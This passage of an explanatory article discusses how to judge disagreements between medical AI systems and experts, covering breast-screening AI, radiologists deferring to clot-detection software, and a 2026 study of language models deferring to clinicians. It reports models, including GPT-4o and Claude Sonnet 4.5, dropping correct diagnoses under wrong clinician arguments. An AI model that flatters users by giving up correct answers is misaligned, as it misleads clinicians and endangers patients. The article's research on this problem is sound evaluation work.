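Still, overruling the AI was usually sensible. The published error rates imply that this final review prevented about 3,900 unnecessary recalls and missed about 117 cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged. Roughly 3% of the women whose flags it overruled therefore had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study.

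Some of the AI's 93 correct flags may also have been lucky. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location in 84 of these women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. A later diagnosis can therefore make a flag look right when the software was reacting to something harmless. Some cancers found three years later may not have been visible on the first scan.

The choice of follow-up can change whether the AI or the experts appear more accurate. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same AI on scans from 115,973 women. It detected 91% of the cancers that the original screening had found, but it couldn't beat that screening on a measure that counted only those cancers. Including 39 months of follow-up made the comparison fairer because it added cancers that the original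 screening had not found. On this measure, the AI detected 54% of all cancers and the first human reader 44%.

Researchers don't always wait for later outcomes. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a review of AI in breast screening, found that two of six studies counted only cancers found at screening. The other four also counted cancers found during 12 or 24 months of follow-up.

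Evidence from long follow-up can be out of date by the time it arrives. Kelly and colleagues set the AI's threshold using older scans, then ran the AI on new ones in 2023 without letting it affect patients' care. It flagged 11% to 12% of women at the two screening services, compared with 6.5% in the older data, and the researchers had to adjust the threshold. A record of past disagreements is a safe guide only if the software, the scanners and the patients haven't changed too much.

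Follow-up also can't settle questions such as whether a doctor's note is complete. For these, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review random samples, including cases where the model and the original clinicians agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The reviewers shouldn't see the model's output first. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

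### When radiologists stop objecting

Disagreements between experts and an AI system can disappear from the record because one side defers to the other. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 389 radiologists at an American hospital system and 117,063 scans checked by software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second.

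The drop could mean that radiologists learned to recognise when the software was right, or that they became too willing to defer to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because their main record of the truth is the diagnosis in the radiologists' own reports. If a radiologist wrongly accepts the software's finding, both the radiologist and the software appear correct.

Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they probably weren't typical. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software didn't detect, 54% of the repeat scans showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. This doesn't prove that the software was right the first time, because the clot may have dissolved during treatment. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the software, but that could easily happen even if radiologists became better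 or worse at handling a small number of disputed scans.

### When a model gives in to clinicians

Language models can also defer to clinicians. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one experiment, they showed each model a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and told it to do its own analysis. A list that omitted the right diagnosis reduced the models' chance of including it by an average of 5.4 percentage points. An expert list that contained it raised that chance by 20.4 points, though some of this gain probably came from copying the list.

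In another experiment, each model chose a diagnosis, and a simulated clinician then argued for a different one. The table shows how often models changed their diagnosis when the clinician was right, and how often they replaced a correct diagnosis with a plausible but wrong one.

| Model | Accepted a correct argument | Accepted a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
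| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o's final answer is almost no help in judging whether the model or the clinician was right. If clinicians are right in half of their disagreements with a model, the clinician is right 51% of the time when GPT-4o switches to the clinician's diagnosis, and about 80% of the time when GPT-5 with reasoning switches. A switch by GPT-5 is therefore useful evidence, but GPT-5 also keeps its own wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the clinician is right.

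Giving reasons didn't always make the clinician more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the clinician explained the wrong one, and 74% of the time when the clinician only asserted it. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the exact rates matter less than how widely they varied. In the experiment with lists, Lopez and colleagues also had the clinician admit to being unsure with three of the models, and in all three this offset the harm from a misleading list.

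Changing a model's forecasts to match the experts' also removes the evidence needed to judge whether its disagreement was useful. Suppose a model gives 80% to 100 claims, then changes its forecasts to 30% because the experts give 30%. The disagreement set is now empty. If 60 of the claims come true, the model and the experts both have a Brier score of 0.33, although a forecast of 60% for each claim would have scored 0.24. Someone who saw only the final forecasts could not tell that the model's original forecasts contained useful information.

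If the model switches to the experts' answer only some of the time, the remaining disagreements are a biased sample, because they include only cases where it kept its first answer. Its accuracy in those cases may be a poor guide to how often its first answer is right.

A model should still revise its diagnosis when a doctor reports a new biopsy result, so an evaluator needs to record the model's answer both before and after showing it the experts' opinion. The evaluator can use the first answer to judge whether the model's independent disagreement deserves any weight, and the second to judge whether it responds sensibly to what the experts know. For models that defer too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's diagnosis before the clinician offers one. In PRAIM, the radiologists likewise had to judge each scan before they could see an alert.
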